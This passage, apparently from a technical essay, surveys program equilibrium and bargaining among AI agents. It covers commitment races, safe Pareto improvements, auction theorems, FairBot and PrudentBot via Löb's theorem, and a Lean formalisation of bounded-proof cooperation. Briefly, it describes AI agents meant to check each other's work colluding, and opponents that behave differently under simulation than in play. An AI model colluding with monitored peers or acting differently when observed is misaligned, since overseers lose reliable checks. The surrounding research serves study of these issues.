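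Stating this as a theorem requires a definition of a threat. A bank that warns it will repossess a house after missed payments is protecting its own money, and would repossess whether or not the warning influenced the borrower. Commenters on Samin's post argue that such a warning isn't a threat, and Samin agrees. On this view, whether something is a threat depends on what the other side would have done if it had expected no concession. If the other side's program is readable, it may be possible to prove what it would have done. Otherwise, one has to guess. Even a correct theorem shows only that threats don't benefit the side making them, so an opponent that miscalculates may still make one.

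One commenter doubts that the rule would stop threats even among agents that understand each other. The target wants to settle on resisting so that the threatener adapts to its policy, but the threatener has the same reason to settle on threatening whatever the target does. The argument for resisting doesn't show whose policy comes first.

This leads to a commitment race, a term from Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem*. If the other side will adapt to what it learns about you, you gain by committing before you learn about the other side. Suppose the buyer commits to paying at most 70 before the seller has committed to anything. A seller that adapts will take 70, which is better than no sale. But the seller can reason the same way and commit to a minimum of 90. If each commits before seeing the other's commitment, they never trade, although any price between 60 and 100 would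 have helped both.

Agents that try to be fair can still end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines a fair share using the Nash bargaining solution and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and these two standard formulas can give different answers. When the systems meet years later, they end up at war. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem in practice, but argues that software makes them more likely because an agent can bind itself just by changing its code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments dual-use because it can help with both cooperation and extortion.

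An owner could forbid an agent to make a binding demand before it has read the other side's. This rule is a simple safety property, but two agents that both follow it will wait for each other forever. At least one needs another way to start, or a deadline after which it leaves.

### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents can't agree on what is fair, they may still be able to make their disagreements less costly. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who either demands the desert or refrains, with the army in support:

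| | Other refrains | Other demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Demand** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

Nobody knows how the representatives will play this game, and they may end up at war. The countries could also leave their armies at home. Conflicting demands would then do no damage and give each country a payoff of 1. Neither dares to do this alone, because the other would invade.

The solution is for each country to give its representative a new instruction, which applies only if the other country does the same. The representatives must leave the armies at home, but if both demand the desert, they must treat the result as if it were still −3 for each country. They then face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. If both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and every other outcome is worth the same as before.

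Oesterheld and Conitzer call a new game a safe Pareto improvement on the old one if every player is certain to do at least as well in it, however the players' representatives play. The theorem compares each play of the old game with the corresponding play of the new one, and it makes two assumptions about the representatives: they ignore any action that is always worse than another, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and in the scale of the payoffs. A proof assistant could check the comparison of payoffs, but the second assumption is a claim about behaviour. It is plausible for a program that computes its choice from the payoffs alone. A language-model agent reads a description of the game and might well react to the labels, so someone would have to test whether the assumption holds for that agent.

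Finding such an improvement can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in their basic setting, so no fast general method is known. It becomes easier if players can attach new outcomes to their choices. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a scheme in which players choose moves in a symbolic game and commit to real actions and payments that depend on the result. In a version of Chicken where one player has an extra, inferior option, this turns every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5. Each player's payoff from a crash rises from −9 to −2, the best payoff stays at 5, and the strategic problem is unchanged. In experiments on randomly generated games, allowing payments between players made such improvements substantially more common and larger.

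The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on these methods in April 2026. The agenda's main argument for them is that the agents don't have to agree on a fair split. But it also lists reasons an agent might decline to use them. The other side may demand more if conflict becomes less damaging, and the two sides may disagree about which improvement to use.

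*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate whenever their original choices would be wasteful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the dispute between 80 and 90, the buyer would gain 10 by conceding and the seller 20, so they would trade somewhere between those prices. Both do better than under random refusal. But random refusal was meant to deter the seller from demanding 90, and with renegotiation the seller gets at least 20 even if it makes that demand.

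The agenda's remedy is to require an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had refused to take part in the improvement. This requirement, too, compares two runs, one of which never happens. The results of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume that agents can precisely verify such properties of each other. Whether some improvements could work without precise verification is, according to the agenda, an open question.

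### Theorems about auctions and other mechanisms

Instead of facing each other directly, agents can submit reports to a mechanism, a set of rules that turns reports into an outcome. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey proved in 1961 that no bid does better than bidding one's true value, whatever the others bid. Suppose a buyer values the item at 100 and the highest rival bid is 80. Any bid above 80 wins at a price of 80, for a gain of 20, and a bid below 80 forgoes that gain. If the highest rival bid is 110, the buyer can win only by bidding more than 110, and would then lose 10.

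*A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers for Basic Auction Theory* (2013) starts with Vickrey's theorem, partly because a familiar result helps economists trust the tools. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes a proof in Isabelle. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) covers auctions of several goods at once and uses Isabelle to export a runnable program from the verified definition. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) notes that Isabelle work on such auctions established basic properties, such as that prices are never negative, and goes further by proving truthfulness from the auction's own code. Truthfulness compares the outcome of an honest bid with that of every other bid, so like secrecy it relates two runs of the program.

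The largest collection is *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), a Lean library of 986,391 lines that formalises 20 research papers completely and 4 partly. Garg used language models to produce the formalisations. The modules include truthfulness in auctions, ranked-choice counts in voting, and methods for limiting envy in fair division. The library also contains Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on stable matching and Roth's 1982 work on incentives in matching. A matching is stable if no two participants would rather have each other than the partners they got. Roth showed that no procedure can always produce a stable matching and also make honesty the best policy for everyone. Garg doesn't list bargaining among the main modules.

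Garg warns that most errors arise in translating a paper's statements into Lean. Each paper therefore has a short file of definitions and theorems for a person to review, but nobody has validated the shared library definitions in the same way. In a separate library with the same name, by Bei and colleagues, human experts write the main definitions.

All of these theorems are about mechanisms. Vickrey's theorem shows that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction, but it doesn't show that any particular agent bids honestly. For that, the owner needs a theorem that the agent bids *v* for every value *v*. If a language-model bidder bids 70 to get a bargain, it loses to the rival bid of 80, and Vickrey's theorem is still true. An honest agent can also be in the wrong mechanism. If winners pay their own bids, an agent that bids its true value of 100 gains nothing even when it wins.

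No auction rule solves the two-sided problem so neatly. Suppose the buyer reports the most it would pay, the seller reports its cost, and a broker sets the price halfway between them. Honest reports of 100 and 60 give a price of 80, but if the buyer reports 70, the price falls to 65 and the buyer gains 35 instead of 20. The broker could stop either side from improving its own price by lying if it charged the buyer the seller's reported cost and paid the seller the buyer's reported limit. But the buyer would then pay 60 and the seller would receive 100, so someone else would have to contribute 40. A price fixed in advance at 80 also removes the incentive to lie, without a subsidy, but it prevents every trade in which the seller's cost is above 80 or the buyer's limit is below 80.

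Vickrey's theorem also considers one bidder at a time, but agents that can make conditional commitments can act together. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions that when all sellers promise to match their competitors' prices, each seller's best strategy is to charge the monopoly price. Duclaux and colleagues model this kind of collusion as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. In a second-price auction with two bidders who value the item at 100 and 80, the second can commit to bidding 0 if the first commits to paying it 30. The first bidder then gains 70 instead of 20, the second gains 30 instead of nothing, and the seller receives 0 instead of 80.

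## Agents that cooperate when they find a proof

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, an agent that searches for a proof instead of comparing texts as the exact-copy program does. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. After the buyer and seller agree on 80, the buyer's FairBot pays if it can prove that the seller's program ships the goods, and the seller's FairBot ships them if it can prove that the buyer's program pays.

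FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic is enough because one can encode programs and proofs as numbers, which turns a claim about what a program does into a claim about numbers. FairBot cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent does too, so it is unexploitable if everything PA proves about the programs is true.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

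For any statement φ, let □φ be the arithmetical statement that a PA proof of φ exists. Let *p* mean that the buyer's program pays and *q* that the seller's program ships. If both programs are FairBots, then (with ↔ for "exactly when")

*p* ↔ □*q* and *q* ↔ □*p*.

The buyer's program pays only if it finds a proof that the seller's program ships, and the seller's program ships only if it finds a proof that the buyer's program pays. A proof about either program seems to need a proof about the other inside it, without end, so it looks as if neither program can ever start. Mutual defection also looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. If the rule were simply "cooperate exactly when the other does", *p* and *q* could both be true or both be false.

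A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. PA can prove each of the following lines, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies":

1. □*q* → *p* and □*p* → *q*. This is half of each program's definition.
2. (□*p* ∧ □*q*) → (*p* ∧ *q*). This combines the two halves.
3. □(*p* ∧ *q*) → (□*p* ∧ □*q*). A proof that both cooperate contains a proof for each.
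4. □(*p* ∧ *q*) → (*p* ∧ *q*). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. *p* ∧ *q*. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that both programs cooperate. Both programs find it, so the buyer's program pays and the seller's program ships. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this, in an unpublished draft. The derivation uses only the two rules, so the programs can be written in different programming languages and share no code.

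The same argument can also lead to defection. If two programs each defect when they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, then both defect. The same five lines prove this, with *p* and *q* now standing for "defects". FairBots cooperate because they are programmed to cooperate when they can prove that the other cooperates, and to defect otherwise.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

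Löb's theorem shows that PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ, even though whatever has a proof ought to be true. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ amounts to "PA is consistent", so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), which treats the theorem as an obstacle for agents that reason about their own beliefs, lists what its proof requires. There are three rules about □:

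- Necessitation: if PA proves φ, it also proves □φ.
- Distributivity: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- Axiom 4: PA proves □φ → □□φ.

The other ingredient is self-reference. Gödel's technique provides a statement *s* for which PA proves *s* ↔ (□*s* → φ). Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves:

1. □*s* → (□□*s* → □φ), from the definition of *s*, by necessitation and distributivity.
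2. □*s* → □φ, because axiom 4 supplies □□*s*.
3. □*s* → φ, from the assumption.
4. *s*, because line 3 is what *s* stands for.
5. □*s*, by necessitation.
6. φ, from lines 3 and 5.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw, and to explain why, they imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus "cooperates" by staying mild when it could mutate and put its host in hospital, but nobody would cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

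Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates with a program X if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with an extra axiom stating that PA is consistent. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot.

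That test needs the stronger system because agents like FairBot defect against DefectBot when PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that they defect therefore requires proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would also prove that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, it would defect even against itself.

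### Computing the outcome of a match

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent uses a formula about how its opponent acts towards it and towards a fixed list of simpler agents to decide what to do. Every statement about an action in the formula must be inside a □, so the agent responds only to what is provable. CliqueBot, which cooperates with exact copies of itself, is not a modal agent because it responds to the opponent's text.

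A match between two modal agents gives a set of equations like *p* ↔ □*q*. Barasz and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem from provability logic, the logic of □, to show that these equations have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. The logic also provides a finite procedure for finding it.

The procedure uses a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each world, □φ is true if φ is true at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed statement is true there. The values at each world depend only on the worlds below it, so they can be computed in order from world 0. A boxed statement that becomes false stays false, and once a step changes no boxed statement, no later step will. With n boxed statements, the procedure therefore ends after at most n + 1 steps.

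World 0 corresponds to supposing that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. World 1 corresponds to supposing that PA is consistent but proves that it isn't. Assuming that PA proves only truths, all such suppositions are false, so what the agents actually do is given only by the values that persist further up the chain.

Consider FairBot against PrudentBot. Let *f* mean that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, *g* that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, and *d* that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ¬ for "not", so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. The equations are:

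- *d* ↔ □⊥, because "DefectBot cooperates" is a statement that PA refutes.
- *f* ↔ □*g*.
- *g* ↔ □*f* ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬*d*). The last part expresses a PA+1 proof of ¬*d* as a PA proof that ¬*d* follows if PA is consistent.

The two rightmost columns show what would happen if PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, which replaces the last part with □¬*d*.

| World | *d* | *f* | *g* | *f*, both tests in PA | *g*, both tests in PA |
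|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | false | false |

At world 1, □⊥ and *d* are false because ⊥ is false at world 0. The DefectBot test still passes at world 1, because the supposition "PA is consistent" is false at world 0, which makes the implication trivially true. The test passes at world 2 because *d* is false at world 1. Nothing changes at higher worlds, and both agents cooperate.

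When both tests use PA, the weaker PrudentBot defects at world 1, because *d* is true at world 0 and so □¬*d* is false at world 1. FairBot defects one world later, and the match ends in mutual defection.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) describes a Haskell program that efficiently computes the outcomes of such match-ups. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* applies the same possible-worlds method by hand to a variant of FairBot.

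The formulas also show why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts against DefectBot. Suppose an agent's formula mentions only how the opponent treats the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot provably cooperates with the agent, just as CooperateBot does. The formula can't distinguish the two opponents, so the agent cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

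### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but it gives little sense of how either program could begin. A small change to one of them makes the reasoning explicit. Let the seller's program still be FairBot, so *q* ↔ □*p*. Let the buyer's program pay if it can prove "if there is a proof that I pay, the seller's program ships":

*p* ↔ □(□*p* → *q*).

The seller's code implies □*p* → *q*: if there is a proof that the buyer pays, the seller ships. The buyer's program finds a proof of this statement and pays. The seller's program then finds a proof that the buyer pays, and ships. The buyer's program is still unexploitable, meaning it never pays unless the seller ships. If it pays, checking the proof that led it to pay proves that it does, so □*p* is true and *q* follows.

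Payor's lemma, named after James Payor, extends the idea to groups. It states that if □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* is provable, then so is *x*. The proof in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* has six lines:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is true whatever *x* is.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, the assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
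5. □(□*x* → *x*), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof of Payor's Lemma needs neither axiom 4 nor Gödel's self-referential statement. Let *x* mean that everyone in a group cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls the group trustworthy if □*x* → *x* holds, meaning that a proof that the group will cooperate is enough to make it cooperate. If every member cooperates when it finds a proof that the group is trustworthy, the lemma's assumption holds, so everyone cooperates. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* states the result for three agents and estimates that the method is about three times as efficient as using Löb's theorem, measured by proof length and complexity.

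That saving matters when agents can search only for short proofs, but according to *Is there only one FairBot?*, Payor's condition for cooperating is equivalent to FairBot's. Payor's lemma and Löb's theorem may differ more when agents assign probabilities to statements instead of proving them. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that Löb's theorem fails in theories that assign probabilities to statements about themselves, and discusses a proposed version of Payor's lemma for that setting.

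### Running the opponent's program

A program that simulates its opponent can avoid an endless loop of simulations by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a run that cooperates outright. Every run above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain has 1/ε runs on average, counting the original. If ε is 0.01, that is 100 runs.

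In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. DefectBot therefore gains 3ε on average against the simulating program, which loses ε. With ε at 0.01, the program loses an average of 0.01 per game against a defector and scores 2 against a copy of itself. An opponent that cooperates with probability *c* scores 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*c* on average. If ε is below 2/3, the opponent does best by always cooperating (*c* = 1), so two copies of the program form a program equilibrium.

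The calculation assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. An opponent that can tell the difference can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. The simple construction also fails with three players, because each program then has to simulate two others, and if ε is below 1/2, the simulations can multiply faster than they end.

Levine reports that advocates of simulation consider it more robust and easier to follow than Löbian reasoning. An agent that uses simulation also only needs to run its opponent's code, not analyse it. Duclaux and colleagues see the two methods as closely related, since a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does.

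### What robust cooperation depends on

The case for FairBot is that two programs can cooperate even if their code has no text in common, and that neither can be exploited. Both claims depend on assumptions that would be hard to satisfy outside a formal model.

Each side has to see the code that the other side actually runs, because FairBot's proof is only about the code it is given. If a seller hands over FairBot's code but runs DefectBot, a buyer running FairBot pays for goods that never arrive, even though its proof is correct. LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge that reading each other's source code would be unusual even among artificial agents, and treat it as the limiting case of the partial information that agents normally have.

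Two FairBots can cooperate while using different proof systems if both systems include a common system in which Löb's theorem holds, and that common system can prove that they include it. Barasz and colleagues even show that a FairBot using PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. But other opponents can exploit the FairBot with the false axiom. One example is a program that cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that 0 = 1. It never finds one, so it always defects. The false axiom implies that such a proof exists, so the FairBot "proves" that the program will cooperate, and cooperates with it.

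The opponent's good behaviour also has to be provable in the right system. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation. This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with its copies, but PrudentBot defects against it, because PA+1 cannot prove that the agent defects against DefectBot without proving its own consistency. A stronger system would solve this case, but Barasz and colleagues construct a sequence of increasingly slow FairBots for which no fixed strength is enough. For every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, there is a point in the sequence after which it reaches mutual cooperation with none of them.

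Some opponents may not cooperate with well-behaved agents. For any two modal agents that behave differently, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no agent can do best against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally, and consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might plausibly meet. They leave open whether this judgement about likely opponents can be made precise.

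A program that searched through all PA proofs would never return an answer against DefectBot, because it would never run out of proofs to check. LaVictoire and colleagues avoid this by letting agents consult an oracle that determines whether a statement has a proof, and they call such agents computationally intractable. Their Haskell program is fast only because it starts from the agents' formulas, whereas a real agent would have to extract the relevant facts from code. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that FairBots still cooperate if the limit is large enough.

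Finally, the agents must aim for the same outcome. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The Prisoner's Dilemma at least has an obvious outcome to aim for, mutual cooperation. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes that FairBot on one side and PrudentBot on the other form a strong Nash equilibrium, so even if both players switch programs together, they can't both gain.

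Bargaining has no such target. Suppose the buyer's program agrees to a price of 80 if it proves that the seller's program agrees to 80, and the seller's program does the same for 90. Neither finds a proof, and they don't trade. Barasz and colleagues concede that in other games, the natural counterparts of FairBot turn the game into a coordination or bargaining problem and don't help to solve it. Some games no longer have an equilibrium when players choose modal agents to play for them. In matching pennies, one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that however a player randomizes among modal agents, the other player has a reply that wins almost every time.

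### The theory in Lean

A. M. Berns's *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026), an open-source library for the Lean proof assistant, formalises part of this theory. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it mechanises the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues with unbounded provability, but does not include proof lengths, an evaluator or a model of partial transparency.

With unbounded provability, FairBot's rule depends on whether any proof exists, however long. So a theorem that two FairBots cooperate doesn't establish how long the search will take or what the programs will do if it stops early. An evaluator would formally define how to run an agent's program step by step. Without one, the theorems describe only the agents' formulas, and someone has to show separately that a program behaves as its formula prescribes. A model of partial transparency would cover agents that see only part of each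 other's code or past behaviour.

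## Cooperation with limited proof length, formalised in Lean

An agent that has to act can't search through all proofs, as FairBot does. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a proof budget of k symbols:

```
DupocBot(k), facing an opponent:
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows that
    the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k):
        cooperate
    otherwise:
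        defect
```

Only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols, so DupocBot(k) always finishes. It is unexploitable at every k if its proof system proves only true statements.

The limit on proof length can change what a program does. Critch and colleagues show this with CupodBot(k), which reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because 10 characters are too few to prove anything about DefectBot. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, CupodBot has plenty of room for the proof and defects.

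Two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large, because each one's proof search succeeds. As with two FairBots, the search might seem to require an endless chain of proofs, which no finite budget could hold. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% predicted that the search would fail.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

The reason is a theorem that Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved for proofs of limited length. Let S be the agents' proof system, and let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof in S of at most k symbols. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function. The theorem is:

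If S proves "for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then there is a threshold above which S proves p(k) for every k.

Roughly, f(k) must grow faster than the length of the proof needed in S to verify a proof of about log k symbols.

For DupocBot, p(k) means "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy", and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. S can prove this from the program's code. The theorem then implies p(k) for every k above some threshold, so both copies cooperate.

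Critch's proof follows the one for Löb's original theorem but counts symbols along the way. It uses a self-referential statement ψ(k), for which S proves

ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)).

Here g(k) is a budget much smaller than f(k), though it still grows faster than log k. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
2. S can verify that proof, which gives a somewhat longer proof of □_g(k) ψ(k).
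3. Together with the definition of ψ(k), these two proofs yield a proof of p(k). For large k, it has fewer than f(k) symbols.
4. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true.
5. Lines 1 to 4 establish □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), which is ψ(k) itself. They do so for all large k at once, in one proof of some fixed length N.
6. To get ψ(k) for a particular k, one substitutes that number at the end. The total length is about 2N + log k, which is below g(k) for large k.
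7. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows by line 5.

One general proof covers every budget k, so there is no regress. Applying it to a particular k adds only as many symbols as k has binary digits. Raising k from a million to a trillion therefore adds only about 20 symbols to the proof.

Critch proved that any two agents, even with different code and budgets, cooperate if their budgets are large enough and each provably cooperates whenever a short enough proof shows that the other does. The limit on that proof's length has to increase with the length of the opponent's code, since longer programs take longer to reason about.

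The approach also works for programs that act randomly. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least one half, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%.

### From assumptions to Lean

These results depend on assumptions about the proof system. Critch and colleagues left the system unspecified and assumed, among other things, that it can verify any of its own proofs with an amount of work proportional to the proof's length. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system and proved in Lean what the argument needs.

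Their system S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra constants, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an added axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the total number of symbols across all its steps.

The agents look for proofs in S, while people and AI systems use Lean to prove theorems about S and the agents. The Lean theorem that two DupocBots cooperate implies that a suitable proof in S exists, but nobody has to write it out.

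In Lean, each agent is a program represented as data and built from a few kinds of instruction, such as playing a fixed action, simulating a program or searching for a proof of a given statement within k symbols. An evaluator defines what each program plays against each opponent. The result of a search instruction depends on whether a proof of at most k symbols exists. Every outcome is then a theorem of a standard form, for example that DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

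The work comes to about 159,000 lines of Lean and 11,000 theorems and lemmas:

| Part | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| System S, programs, evaluator, and bounded Löb's theorem with one assumption unproved | 23,000 |
| Proof of that assumption | 96,000 |
| Outcomes for 12 programs | 20,000 |
| Programs that see each other only partially | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 6,000 |

The assumption that took 96,000 lines to prove is line 2 of the argument above. If a statement has a proof of ℓ symbols, S must be able to prove that such a proof exists without using too many more symbols. Duclaux and colleagues proved an upper bound that is a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This is much weaker than the bound proportional to ℓ that Critch and colleagues had assumed, but it suffices because the argument only verifies proofs whose length is a power of log k, and the sixteenth power of such a length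 is less than k when k is large enough.

AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the code in about two months, while people designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure. The code contains no `sorry` and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The results depend on ten definitions and on Foundation, an existing Lean library for mathematical logic, so a reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to read all 159,000 lines. The ten definitions fix the axioms of S, the length of a proof, the meaning of □ₖ, the way numbers encode programs and formulas, the statement each search looks for, and what each program plays. These definitions still need careful reading. For example, if the definition of proof length left out some symbols, Lean would still accept theorems about budgets, but they wouldn't mean what readers think they mean.

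An earlier workshop version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs and their 45 pairings, including each program against itself. People wrote proofs of all 45 outcomes by hand. An AI pipeline that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into Lean theorems then proved 40 of them again on its own. That is a good result for automation, though the theorems were already known to be provable.

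The November paper covers 78 pairings of 12 programs. It decides 69 and reduces the other nine to open questions about proof length.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

One of the 69 was an open problem, Critch and colleagues' conjecture that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. They considered a simple argument for it but pointed out a gap. The argument is that the programs look like mirror images, so they should play opposite actions, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. The mirror image isn't exact, though, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker.

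The axiom about the two constants closes this gap. Since S doesn't specify which constant is 0, swapping the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. DupocBot(k) looks for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with it. Swapping the actions everywhere in that statement, including inside the programs it mentions, turns it into "DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)", which is what CupodBot(k) tries to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail.

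If both searches succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that CupodBot cooperates. This is impossible if S proves only true statements, so both searches fail and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and scores 3, while CupodBot cooperates and scores −1.

This happens at every k, so CupodBot can't protect itself by searching for longer proofs. With large budgets, two copies of CupodBot both defect, just as they would with unlimited budgets. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate, even though CupodBot looks friendlier because it cooperates by default.

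### A mistake in a worked example

Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID, a program meant to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. In an exercise marked as easy, their answer is that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, which seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", and that makes DIMCID defect. From this, bounded Löb's theorem gives an actual proof that DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does. The result also settles another open problem from the 2022 paper by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID defect against each other.

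The mistake remained in a paper about this kind of self-reference. An owner who gave an agent this rule would probably consider it a sensible precaution, but the agent would never cooperate with anyone. Proving outcomes in Lean can catch such errors before an agent runs, provided someone thinks to state the theorem that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot.

### The cost of proving that a search failed

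In the nine undecided pairings, the outcome depends on whether a program can prove, within its own budget, a statement that is true only because another search fails. Proving this can be hard even though the failed search covered only proofs of at most k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues use a small program, AntiBot, to show why.

AntiBot(k) searches for a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so its conclusion would be false. S proves only true statements, so no such proof exists. AntiBot therefore defects, but S cannot prove this within k symbols. This shows that S cannot always prove within k symbols what a program does after a failed search for a proof of that length.

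AntiBot is similar to a bounded version of the sentence behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) uses such a sentence, which states that it has no proof of length at most m. A longer proof in S can still establish what AntiBot does, because there are only finitely many shorter proofs to rule out. How much longer it has to be is an open question.

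The answer matters when DupocBot meets CupodTrollBot(k), which cooperates with everyone except exact copies of CupodBot(k). CupodTrollBot checks for such copies by searching for a proof that the opponent's text is the same as CupodBot's. DupocBot's text is different, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove this within its own limit of k symbols.

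S can easily prove that the two texts are different. But to conclude that CupodTrollBot's search fails, S also has to rule out a proof in S that the texts are the same. Such a proof would give a contradiction, and S can't assume its own consistency, so it has to prove that it contains no contradiction of about k symbols. If this consistency proof fits into the budget, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

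CupodTrollBot could avoid the problem by comparing the texts directly. DupocBot could then follow the comparison and, with a large enough budget, would prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates. A designer who wants other agents to verify a program should therefore avoid making its good behaviour depend on a search that finds nothing.

### The open question about consistency proofs

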